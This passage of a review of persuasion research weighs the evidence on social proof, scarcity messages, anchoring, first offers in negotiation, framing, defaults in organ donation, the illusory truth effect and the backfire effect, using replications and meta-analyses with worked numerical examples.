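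The evidence is mixed on whether people give advice more weight because it comes from an AI. Whether they give it more or less weight seems to depend on the task and on whether they have seen the system fail. The experiments all used systems much weaker than today's, so both the trust people place in AI advice and the trust it deserves have probably changed since.

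## Social proof and scarcity

People also follow others who have no title or expertise, a tendency that Cialdini calls social proof. They may do so for two reasons. In informational influence, people assume that others know something, as when a traveller picks the busier of two restaurants. In normative influence, they go along to avoid standing out, like someone who joins a standing ovation for a play they found dull.

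Informational influence can be good reasoning. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that everybody has a 90% chance of getting it right. One person thinks the answer is A, and three others say B. If all four judged independently, the odds in favour of B are

(0.9³ × 0.1) / (0.1³ × 0.9) = 81 to 1

so the person should switch. But if two of the three simply copied the other one, the crowd provides only one person's worth of evidence, and the odds are even. What others do is a good guide only if they made up their own minds.

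Social proof is easy to spot because the persuader has to mention others, such as neighbours, past customers or an AI that appears to have been persuaded. It deserves suspicion when nobody can check the number or tell who the group is, as when a shopping chatbot says "everyone loves this one".

### Asch's line experiment

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would go along with a group that was obviously wrong. Each session usually had seven to nine students, and all but one were working for Asch. They looked at a line and called out in turn which of three other lines was the same length. The real participant answered next to last. On 12 of the 18 trials everyone else gave the same wrong answer, which was off by at least three quarters of an inch. People who did the task without a group made almost no mistakes.

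*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those 12 trials. People often misquote this share of answers as a share of participants. About three quarters of the participants gave in to the group at least once, and the rest never did. If everyone had had the same 36.8% chance of giving in on each trial, only about 0.4% would have held out through all 12, so some people gave in often and others hardly at all. In a Bosnian replication listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 59% gave in at least once.

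Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments based on Asch's line-judgment task, with 4,627 participants from 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, but experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. Those that copied Asch's procedure exactly averaged 25%. Conformity was higher in collectivist countries, where people give more weight to the goals of their group. In the United States, it had declined since the 1950s. People in the American experiments conformed more when the lines were closer in length, which suggests that some were using the group's answers as evidence.

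If people conform to avoid standing out (normative influence), they should conform less when the group can't find out their answers. Bond and Smith expected this but found no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against normative influence, because just 14 of the experiments hid the answers from the group, and those may have differed from the rest in other ways. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* also points out that answering privately while everyone else answers aloud may itself affect how people respond.

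Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment at the University of Bern, with five actors in each group and 202 students in the final analysis. Without payment, the students gave wrong answers on 33% of the trials in which the actors answered wrongly. A second group received one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25%. A franc is a small reward, so larger ones might reduce conformity further.

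Payment doesn't always have this effect. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues in which a chance to win $20 cut conformity by about half on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. This makes sense if both kinds of influence are at work, because money gives people a reason to risk looking odd when they can see the right answer, and more reason to consult the crowd when they can't. The study had only 90 participants, but in a later online experiment with 391 people, paying for correct answers to trivia questions also moved participants towards the most popular answer.

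The Bern students then answered five political questions aloud, each after hearing the actors all say "yes" or all say "no". For example, 72% said that trade unions should have more power when the actors said yes, compared with 29% when they said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

The 38-point gap and the error rate for lines measure different things, although Franzen and Mader see a close match between them. The gap is the difference between two groups pressured in opposite directions, and nobody answered without hearing the actors first. If the pressure was equally strong in both directions, it shifted answers by about 19 points each way, which would take a 30% baseline to 49%. The students also answered in front of the group, so we can't tell whether any of them changed their minds.

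Conformity in the line task is well supported as an effect on what people say. The evidence lacks the large preregistered study normally required for a "well supported" grade, but a gap of around 25 points has held up across dozens of exact repeats, and Bond and Smith included unpublished dissertations. It is much less clear whether people come to believe the wrong answer.

### Hotel towels

Most persuaders use descriptive-norm messages, which state what other people do, because few can fill a room with actors. In *A Room with a Viewpoint*, Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) tested such messages on cards that asked American hotel guests to reuse their towels. Of the guests who saw a standard card about protecting the environment, 35.1% reused their towels, compared with 44.1% of those whose card said that almost 75% of guests took part. The same odds ratio would increase the supermarket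 volunteer's donors from 30 in a hundred to about 38.

In a second experiment, the most effective message was about guests who had stayed in the same room. Of the guests who saw it, 49.3% reused their towels, compared with 42.8% for the other norm messages combined and 37.2% for the standard card. Informational influence doesn't easily explain this, because a room's previous occupants know no more about towel reuse than anyone else. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that people may overgeneralise a sensible habit of following local customs, or feel connected to others who share something unusual with them.

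Later experiments found much weaker effects. *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (Bohner and Schlüter, 2014) describes a study at an American resort with almost 400 observations per message. Telling guests what others did worked only when the card added that other guests approved of saving energy. At Alpine resorts, neither the hotel-wide message nor the same-room message did significantly better than a standard appeal.

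Bohner and Schlüter then ran their own tests in two German hotels. In the larger one, with 724 observations, 81.9% of guests reused a towel after a norm message and 83.7% after a standard one. The norm message's effect could plausibly range from about 9 points worse to 5 points better, so the study could have missed a small benefit. The same-room message did significantly worse than the hotel-wide one, the opposite of the original result. In the smaller hotel, 93.3% of guests reused a towel after the standard message and 76.5% after the norm messages, but only 30 guests received the standard message.

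The German guests may not have been a fair test. The cards gave the American figure of 75%, which understated towel reuse in the larger hotel, where more than 80% of guests were already reusing towels. But adults from the same area had guessed that only 46% of hotel guests reuse towels, so the figure was probably still higher than the guests expected.

The towel studies also show how pooling can go wrong. Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers combined seven of them in 2016 and reported a Bayes factor of 36, meaning that the data were 36 times as likely if norm messages work as if they don't. But they had added up the raw counts from all seven, as Burger and Caputo did for low-ball, which distorted the result here. Carlsson and three co-authors (2017) showed that adding a third study with a smaller effect than the first two raised this method's combined log odds ratio from 0.340 to 0.361. An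 ordinary meta-analysis of the same three studies gave 0.298, lower than for the first two alone. In their reanalysis, the seven studies provided "at best weak evidence" of an effect, in the words of Replication Index's *Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (2016).

The evidence that norm messages increase towel reuse is mixed.

### Home energy reports

Much better evidence comes from trials with electricity customers. The American company Opower regularly mailed households a report that compared their energy use with that of similar neighbours and gave tips for saving energy. Utilities randomly chose which households received the report and used meters to measure how much energy they used.

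Hunt Allcott's *Social norms and energy conservation* (2011) analysed trials with about 600,000 households and found that reports comparing a home's energy use with its neighbours' cut use by 2.0% on average. For a home that uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day, that equals switching off a 60-watt bulb for ten hours each day. The tenth of households that had used the most energy cut their use by 6.3%, while the tenth that had used the least cut theirs by 0.3%.

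Telling households how their energy use compares with the local average could lead light users to use more. In a small Californian experiment that Wesley Schultz and colleagues published in 2007, households that learned they were below the average increased their consumption, unless the message included a smiley face. Opower's reports also praised efficient households.

Allcott and Todd Rogers (2014) found that households at first saved energy in the days after each report and then began using more again, but this cycle faded as more reports arrived. When utilities stopped sending the reports after two years, the savings shrank by only 10% to 20% a year. At that rate, a 2% saving would still be between 1.0% and 1.5% three years later. Because the savings continued without further comparisons with neighbours, this suggests that people had formed new habits or made lasting changes to their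 homes.

There are two reasons not to credit social proof with the full 2%. The control households received no report, so the trials measured the effect of the whole letter, including the tips and the reminder that energy costs money. In a 2015 analysis of 111 trials with 8.6 million households, Allcott also found that results from the first ten sites substantially overstated how well the reports worked at the next 101, because the early utilities were unusually promising places to try them. The result of even a large randomised trial may therefore not hold elsewhere.

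Evidence supports descriptive-norm messages, but their effects are small. The grade depends mostly on the energy trials, in which people received repeated messages with real, personal figures. There is less evidence for a single line on a card.

### Why scarce things seem better

Scarcity messages tell people that something is running out. Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975) offered students a cookie from a jar that held either ten or two. Students found the cookies more desirable, and thought they should cost more, when there were only two. Their ratings were highest when the jar had just gone from ten cookies to two because other people had wanted them. Cialdini points out that students did not think the scarce cookies tasted any better.

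A half-empty shelf combines scarcity with social proof. It suggests that a product is popular, and shoppers may reasonably conclude that it is good. But "only 2 left" isn't evidence of demand if the shop ordered only three. A deadline has no bearing on quality, but if a discount really does end at midnight, the warning is useful because somebody who wants the product saves money by buying today. There is good reason to distrust a countdown that restarts when the page reloads or a stock figure that never changes.

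An early meta-analysis by Michael Lynn found a correlation of .12 between scarcity and how much people valued a product. Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022), in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, pooled far more evidence, including 193 effects on purchase intentions from studies with 22,655 participants. The average effect on purchase intentions was d = 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.37), which would raise a 30% baseline to about 43% (plausibly 40% to 46%). They adjusted for imprecise rating scales, which makes the figure slightly larger than a plain d.

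These studies measured intentions, and 178 of the 193 effects came from hypothetical set-ups. The check for publication bias was weak too. Barton and colleagues calculated that it would take 20,400 missing studies with null results to make the average non-significant. But that calculation doesn't show how large the effect is, and it assumes that the missing studies average zero, whereas journals are most likely to reject results in the opposite direction. Effects from dissertations averaged 0.35, no smaller than those from journals, which is more reassuring.

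Messages about limited supply, high demand and limited time had similar effects overall, but not for practical products, which people buy to do a job. For these, signs of high demand raised purchase intentions (d = 0.41), while limited supply and deadlines had almost no effect on average (−0.02 and 0.02). This fits the idea that scarcity works partly as information, since other people's purchases are better evidence that a product works than limited supply is. But the average for supply came from only ten effects and the average for deadlines from six, and Barton and colleagues compared many subgroups, so some differences will be due to chance.

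### What happened to real sales

Browne and Swarbrick Jones (2017), in *What works in e-commerce*, pooled about 6,700 experiments from online shops. In each one, the shop showed some visitors a changed version of its site and compared their spending with that of other visitors. The main results appear in Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication. The last column below shows what they would mean for a shop with 30 buyers per hundred visitors, if the average buyer spent the same as before:

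| Message | Gain in revenue per visitor | 30 buyers become |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity: this item is low in stock | 2.9% | 30.9 |
| Social proof: this item is popular or trending | 2.3% | 30.7 |
| Urgency: buy before the deadline | 1.5% | 30.5 |

All three gains are less than one percentage point, compared with about 13 points for scarcity in the studies of purchase intentions. At a more realistic baseline, where 3% of visitors normally buy something, the laboratory average implies that a scarcity message would raise that share to about 5.1%, or some 70% more buyers. The shop experiments imply a rise to only about 3.09%, or nine more buyers in every 10,000 visitors.

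Part of the gap arises because laboratory participants usually see the message, while shop studies average over all visitors, many of whom never reach a product that is low in stock. If only one visitor in five saw the warning and the others spent the same as before, a 2.9% average gain would mean about 14.5% more revenue from those who saw it, which is still far below the laboratory figure. The 2.9% is the relevant figure for a shop deciding whether to add the message, because it covers all visitors.

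The experiments came from Qubit, which VentureBeat's *Analysis of 2 billion user stories explains how to compete with Amazon* (2017) describes as a provider of website optimisation and personalisation. Qubit therefore had a commercial interest in showing that website changes increase sales. Still, the analysis found that cosmetic changes such as button colour, which make up much of what such companies sell, made almost no difference. The larger limitation is that higher sales during a test don't rule out later problems, such as more returned goods or customers who stop trusting the shop.

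A newer project covers nearly 2,000 tests by more than 200 companies, according to Wharton's *Funded Phd Research*. *An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices*, which summarises the findings, reports that price promotions worked best early in a visit and shipping offers worked best on product and checkout pages. These findings don't help settle whether Qubit's ranking of scarcity, social proof and urgency would hold for other companies' customers. The three differ so little that their order could easily change.

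The effect of scarcity messages is supported but small. They reliably raise purchase intentions, but the gain in actual sales is tiny. The shop experiments avoid the usual bias toward publishing positive results because they came from a company's own records. Urgency messages get the same grade with less confidence, because their gain was the smallest and the evidence from real sales comes from a single company.

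## Anchors, frames and defaults

A shop can urge people to buy by warning of low stock, but it can also influence them without urging. It can show a higher "original" price beside the real one (an anchor), call a surcharge for cards a discount for cash (a frame), or pre-tick the box for delivery insurance (a default).

### Anchors

In the best-known experiment from their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman had people spin a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and had people guess the percentage. The typical guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

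Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested anchoring on a much larger scale. Their project, Many Labs 1, retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Participants estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States, after seeing a number that was clearly too high or too low. The anchoring effects ranged from d = 1.17 to 2.42, and all four were significant in every sample. If answers follow a normal curve, even the smallest effect means that a person who saw the high number would give a higher estimate than a person who saw the low number about 80% of the time, compared with 50% if anchors had no effect.

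Those questions were unusually favourable to anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 1,280 comparisons between high and low anchors, found an average effect of g = 0.825. At that size, if 30% of people given a low anchor guessed above some figure, about 66% of those given a high anchor would. The effect stayed large after correction for extensive publication bias. A single anchor compared with none would have a smaller effect, because the high and low anchors in these studies pulled guesses in opposite directions.

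An anchor has to be relevant to the question to work. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 findings across 125 samples, testing each in about half of them. In one of the original studies, people expected a new phone to make 58.1% of its sales in the United States if it was called P97, and 51.9% if it was called P17. Among 6,826 people in the replication, the name made a difference of less than one percentage point (d = 0.04, interval −0.01 to 0.09).

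*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports smaller or no effects for random numbers, so the wheel is a poor guide to anchoring in general. In the same paper, anchors seemed weaker when people had an incentive to be accurate. But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that incentives made little or no difference. The metastudy is better evidence on this point because published studies that offer incentives may differ from the rest in other ways. It also found that anchors had more influence when they were extreme or when people had something else on their minds. They had less influence when they were uninformative, when people had help resisting them, or when people felt they knew the subject.

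Researchers still disagree about why anchoring works. People may start from the anchor and stop adjusting once they reach a plausible answer. Or the anchor may bring to mind facts that fit it, so that a buyer who sees a house listed at $750,000 notices features that support the price, such as oak floors. The metastudy's results fit the adjustment theory better, but Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence that people adjust in only one direction from an anchor. Some of the effect may be sensible, since an asking price is often evidence of what a thing is worth.

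An anchor is suspect when people get it before making their own estimate and nobody can say where it came from. There is good evidence that numbers relevant to a question anchor people's estimates, but the evidence does not support this effect for numbers that merely happen to be nearby.

### Opening high in a negotiation

An opening offer in a negotiation is an anchor, but the evidence for going first is mixed. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 90 studies with 16,334 participants. People who made the first offer got better terms than people who waited (g = 0.42), but three of the four corrected estimates were close to zero or below it.

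The case for opening high is stronger. Ambitious first offers won better terms than moderate ones (g = 1.14). Corrections for publication bias give different results here too. Three of the seven methods that Petrowsky and colleagues tried found no bias, while two others reduced the effect to 0.56 (with an interval that just includes zero) and 0.32. Even an effect of 0.32 would raise a 30% baseline rate by about 13 percentage points.

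Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments with 2,121 people. In the simpler one, participants played a buyer who could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant, and the seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Buyers who faced higher openings made higher counter-offers and higher final offers. But they expected the talks to fail more often and felt worse about the relationship, largely because the opening had made them angry. The seller was a script that never lowered its price, so the experiment measured what buyers would offer rather than what both sides would accept.

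In the pooled studies, ambitious opening offers caused more deadlocks (g = −0.42, from only seven studies). If 30% of talks fail after a moderate opening offer, about 48% would fail after an ambitious one. The price gain from ambitious offers includes only negotiations that ended in a deal, so it overstates what a seller can expect.

Suppose that someone is selling a piano and could always sell it to a dealer for $800. With an opening price of $1,000, private buyers pay $900 on average, and one in ten walks away. Petrowsky and colleagues' data predict an effect of g = 0.45 from opening 10% higher, at $1,100. If sale prices have a standard deviation of $60, the average price rises by

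0.45 × $60 = $27

The pooled effect on deadlocks would raise the share of buyers who walk away from 10% to 19%. The seller's average takings, including sales to the dealer, are then:

| | Opens at $1,000 | Opens at $1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when a private buyer agrees | $900 | $927 |
| Private buyers who walk away | 10% | 19% |
| Average takings if the dealer pays $800 | $890 | $903 |
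| Average takings if the dealer pays $600 | $870 | $864 |

Opening high gains the seller $13 if the dealer pays $800 but loses $6 if the dealer pays $600, because the seller loses more from a failed sale when the dealer pays less. If publication bias has doubled the estimated effect on price, the $13 gain shrinks to about $2. But a 10% higher opening may cause fewer deadlocks than estimated if the underlying studies compared openings that were further apart.

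First offers have less effect when a negotiation covers more than price. Their pooled effect on the terms was 1.17 in negotiations over one issue, 0.35 over two and 0.71 over three or more, though the figure for two comes from only five studies. In the second experiment, a café sale involving several issues, each step up in the opening offer raised buyers' final offers by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 for the plant. An opening offer on several issues can also reveal what the seller cares about most, which the buyer can exploit.

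Opening a negotiation with a high price reliably draws higher counter-offers, but nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories, classrooms and written scenarios. That evidence doesn't settle whether the better price makes up for the deals lost by opening high.

### Gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman introduced the standard test of framing in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. Programme A will save 200 people. Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths: 400 people will die under A, while B offers a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. Both programmes save 200 people on average, since 1/3 × 600 = 200. Yet people tend to choose the certain option when they read about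 lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

In Many Labs 1, the framing effect was d = 0.60, about half the original 1.13, and it was significant in 86% of the samples. An effect of that size would raise the share choosing the certain option from 30% to about 56%. The effect was similar in the United States and other countries, and online and in the laboratory.

Many Labs 2 tested another frame from the 1981 paper. Participants imagined buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and could save a few dollars on one of them by going to another branch of the shop. The total bill and the saving were the same in both versions, but 49% would make the trip when the discount was on the cheap item and 32% when it was on the expensive one. This gap was 17 points, compared with 39 in the original study.

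The wording of a question can matter even more. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said no when asked whether their country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. In 2014, Klein and colleagues found a larger effect, d = 1.96 compared with 0.65 in the original survey.

Gain and loss frames seem to have much less effect in ordinary appeals than in the disease problem, since Saeri and colleagues' review found no difference in donations between them. This may be because the disease problem involves a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, while a request for $10 doesn't.

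Readers can spot a frame by restating the claim the other way round, as deaths instead of survivors or a price instead of a discount, and seeing whether it still appeals. This works on a chatbot's summary as well as on an advertisement. There is good evidence that framing affects hypothetical choices like these, but the evidence does not support using it to increase donations.

### Defaults

Defaults work on people who never make a decision. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-out version, in which people had the option unless they declined it, with an opt-in version. The average effect was d = 0.68 (interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes/no choices, the difference between the two versions averaged 27 percentage points, which would raise a 30% baseline to 57%.

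The results varied widely. The opt-out version did significantly better in 46 cases and significantly worse in two, with no clear difference in the other ten. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated the average, but the methods they used to check are unreliable when effects vary this much. Szaszi and colleagues offer more reassurance, because they doubt that most nudges do much but made an exception for defaults.

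Comparing opt-out with opt-in can also overstate how much an opt-out default raises agreement. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment in which 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. Nearly all of the 40-point gap therefore came from the opt-in default lowering agreement, and replacing a plain question with a pre-ticked box would have gained only three points.

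There are three main explanations, which Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* calls ease, endorsement and endowment:

- Ease: keeping the default takes less effort than changing it.
- Endorsement: people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- Endowment: people feel that they already have the default option, and they dislike losing something more than they like gaining it.

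Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects in studies where they seemed to work through endorsement or endowment. Effects were also larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. These are comparisons between existing studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results. But if endorsement matters, a default should work less well when people distrust whoever set it.

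Asking what will happen if one does nothing helps to identify a default. A default deserves suspicion when it mainly benefits the person who set it and is harder to leave than to accept, like a free trial that renews unless the customer telephones to cancel. There is good evidence that defaults change what people end up signed up for.

### Why more registered donors need not mean more transplants

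Organ donation became the most famous example of a default because of a 2003 comparison of 11 European countries. On average, 98% of people counted as consenting in the opt-out countries, compared with about 15% in the opt-in countries. But the 98% includes everyone who never filled in a form, and in many opt-out countries doctors still need the family's permission.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose that 100 people die in circumstances that would allow donation, and that 15 of them had signed up under an opt-in system. If families agree in 90% of those 15 cases and in 50% of the other 85, there will be

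0.9 × 15 + 0.5 × 85 = 56 donors

Under an opt-out system, nearly all 100 people count as registered. If their families make the same decisions as before, there are still 56 donors. The total could fall to 50 if families agreed in only half of all cases. They might agree less often because they can no longer tell whether the person chose to donate or never thought about it. *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, also raises this problem.

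Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed five countries that switched to an opt-out system. The odds of donation after death were already rising by about 2.7% a year, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the switch look successful. After allowing for that trend, they estimated that the switch lowered the odds by 1.7%, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise.

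Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation with 18 that kept an opt-in system. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people (7%), which chance could explain, while living donors fell by 4.59 per million (29%). Their surveys and experiments suggest that living donors fell because people under an opt-out system are more likely to think there are already enough organs. The fall is less certain than it looks, because three of the six countries switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting transplants. The comparison countries had the pandemic too, but it may have affected them differently.

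The evidence does not show that an opt-out law by itself increases organ donation. Pensions are different because employees who do nothing are enrolled without a relative having to approve. In one American company, 86% of new employees joined the retirement plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

### Compared with the social techniques

Many Labs 1 allows a rough comparison with social influence, because the same people did both kinds of task. They agreed more with a quotation when they thought it came from George Washington than from Osama bin Laden (d = 0.32). In a test of reciprocity as a rule of fairness, they were more willing to admit North Korean reporters to their own country if they had first considered whether North Korea should admit reporters from their country (d = 0.30). These effects were significant in only 47% and 36% of the samples,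 compared with 86% for the disease problem and 100% for anchoring.

The difference is mostly in the size of the effects rather than their reliability. With 50 people per group, a real effect of 0.60 reaches significance about 85% of the time, and a real effect of 0.30 about 32% of the time. Those rates are close to what the laboratories found.

The social techniques have a less consistent record. Door-in-the-face passed its one direct replication, but foot-in-the-door failed three of four, and low-ball still lacks a large preregistered test. For comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 published claims (55%) held up when retested. Anchoring and framing have done better, although the organisers of Many Labs 1 chose some effects because they were already known to be robust. The failure of the P97 study also shows that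 findings about judgement aren't always reliable.

The effects probably differ in size partly because researchers asked people to do different things. A guess is easier to shift than an action, and hardly anyone has a stake in the height of Everest, whereas a donor has to give up money. Defaults avoid that difficulty because they change what happens to people who take no action.

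## Repetition, correction and the backfire effect

A claim tends to seem truer to people who have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Unlike an anchor or a frame, which affects a judgement as people make it, repetition can affect judgements weeks later. The effect also explains a common worry that fact-checking might strengthen a false claim, because a correction usually has to mention it.

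The sign to look for is a claim repeated without new evidence, perhaps in different words. A chatbot promoting an investment might say that "most people regret waiting" and, three turns later, that "waiting is the classic mistake".

### How repetition makes claims seem truer

In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) ran a typical test with 296 American adults. Participants first rated how interesting they found 36 false statements, half of them trivia and half conspiracy theories. They then rated the truth of 72 statements, including those 36, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The researchers randomly chose which half of the statements each person saw first, so the repeated ones were no more plausible than the new ones.

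Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. They found clear signs of publication bias, and an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a significant effect. After correction for publication bias, the average effect was g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If 30% of people would believe a claim the first time they encountered it, about 46% would believe it the second time (plausible range 42% to 49%). This conversion is rougher than usual because the same people normally rate both old and new statements, and many papers left out figures the calculation needs.

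In a preregistered study, Bowes and Fazio found a smaller effect. Repetition raised the average rating from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia and from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories. They report effects of 0.26 and 0.18, but they calculated these by dividing the average change by how much the change varied from person to person. Dividing by the spread of people's ratings, as for an ordinary d, gives about 0.16 for trivia and 0.08 for conspiracy theories. Effects of that size would raise a 30% baseline to about 36% and 33%, respectively.

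The type of claim probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Most experiments use trivia that people can't judge either way, while Bowes and Fazio chose statements that people already tended to doubt. An earlier study found that repetition had about four times as much effect on trivia as on conspiracy theories, but its conspiracy theories were less plausible than its trivia. When Bowes and Fazio matched the two for plausibility, they found no significant difference in their main analysis and a small one in a secondary analysis.

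Researchers disagree about whether repetition makes claims that nearly everyone finds absurd more believable. Ye and colleagues say it doesn't reliably do so for extremely implausible statements, while Bowes and Fazio cite work that found a smaller effect, but still an effect, for highly implausible ones. Both could be right, since a small shift is hard to detect when almost everybody answers "definitely false". The effect is also smaller for news headlines, where the average effect size of 0.17 would raise a 30% baseline to about 37%.

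The effect lasts surprisingly well. It averaged 0.46 in studies that asked about truth with no delay and 0.25 in those that waited more than a week, though it didn't decline steadily in between. An effect of 0.25 would still raise 30% to about 40%. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected 108,600 judgements from 543 people over 33 days and found that some people were consistently more susceptible than others. It is less clear who those people are. In Bowes and Fazio's experiment, repetition affected people inclined to believe conspiracy theories no more than anyone else. Knowing the subject isn't full protection either, since *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found the effect among people who accept the science.

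The leading explanation for why repetition makes a claim more believable is fluency. People find a familiar claim easier to process, and they treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is sensible only when the repetitions come from independent sources.

Repetition increases belief in a claim much less when people judge its truth on first seeing it. The effect averaged 0.10 in studies where they did this, compared with 0.42 where they did an unrelated task, but the protection seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. When participants received some sign that a particular statement was false, repetition made it seem slightly less true on average (g = −0.18). Telling people afterwards which statements were false worked much better than attaching a label, though the averages for these two methods came from only seven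 and five effects.

There is good evidence that repetition makes uncertain claims seem truer, and some evidence of a small effect for headlines and conspiracy theories. These studies measured belief, so they don't show that people who hear a slogan ten times will act on it.

### The experiments that started the worry

Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, revisits five experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 and published in 2010. The participants, students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest, read a realistic but invented news article in which a politician made a misleading claim. A randomly chosen half also read a passage correcting the claim.

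In the first experiment, the article quoted President George W. Bush on the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. Students then rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion.

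Among conservatives, 32% agreed with the claim when they saw no correction, and 64% agreed when they saw one. Among everybody else, agreement fell from 22% to 13% with the correction. The 32-point rise comes from only 33 conservatives, and a result from so small a group is compatible with anything from almost no change to a rise of about 65 points. In their main analysis, which used all 130 students, Nyhan and Reifler did find a significant backfire effect among those right of centre.

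A second experiment found the same pattern for the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Agreement among 60 conservatives rose from 36% to 67%. The other three experiments found no backfire. One of them repeated the Iraq study with simpler wording, and the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives might have cared less about the war by then, but the change of wording or chance could also explain the result.

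### Two theories of backfire

Researchers have proposed two mechanisms, which make different predictions. In the first, worldview backfire, a correction threatens something people care about, so they think up counterarguments and end up with more reasons for the false belief than they started with. This should affect only people with a stake in the claim and be strongest for important issues and firm beliefs.

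A familiarity backfire doesn't require people to have a stake in the claim. The sentence "the vaccine does not cause flu" makes the link between the vaccine and flu more familiar, and people may later remember the link but forget the "not". The effect should therefore grow with time and be worst for claims that people hadn't heard before.

The familiarity version had an outsized influence on advice to journalists and health officials. An earlier recommendation was to avoid mentioning the myth altogether, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World, a blog on which the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky discussed this research. Yet *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports that the only clear demonstration of the effect was an unpublished study of a flyer that set out myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered many of the myths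 as facts and had become less favourable to the vaccine.

*Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017) later reported a similar backfire with vaccine myths. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) repeated that study and added a flyer that listed only the myths, labelled as myths. This flyer should have been especially likely to backfire, but none of the flyers increased false beliefs, either immediately or a week later.

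### The search for backfire

Wood and Porter ran the largest test of the worldview version in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016). They corrected politicians' misleading statements on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and no correction backfired. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

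Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they had chosen the issues expecting to find backfire, and had tried hard to produce it by using the most controversial people and statements in the middle of a presidential campaign. Their study was limited to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who answered soon after reading the corrections, so it doesn't show whether a backfire might develop later.

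Smaller studies had similar results. *Processing political misinformation* tested corrections of Donald Trump's statements in two experiments and found no worldview backfire in either. In 2017 Haglin repeated another of Nyhan and Reifler's studies, on the myth that the flu vaccine can give people flu, and also found no backfire. In the original study, vaccine-averse people who read the correction became less willing to be vaccinated. That would matter to a health official, but it is a different effect from believing the myth more strongly.

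In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) looked for backfire in people's opinions as well as their factual beliefs. Their first experiment involved 2,122 Americans shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, during a national debate about gun laws. Some saw graphs suggesting that gun control reduces deaths, some saw graphs suggesting the opposite, and others saw no evidence. Two more experiments, on the minimum wage and the death penalty, had 1,169 and 686 participants, according to the corrected counts in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

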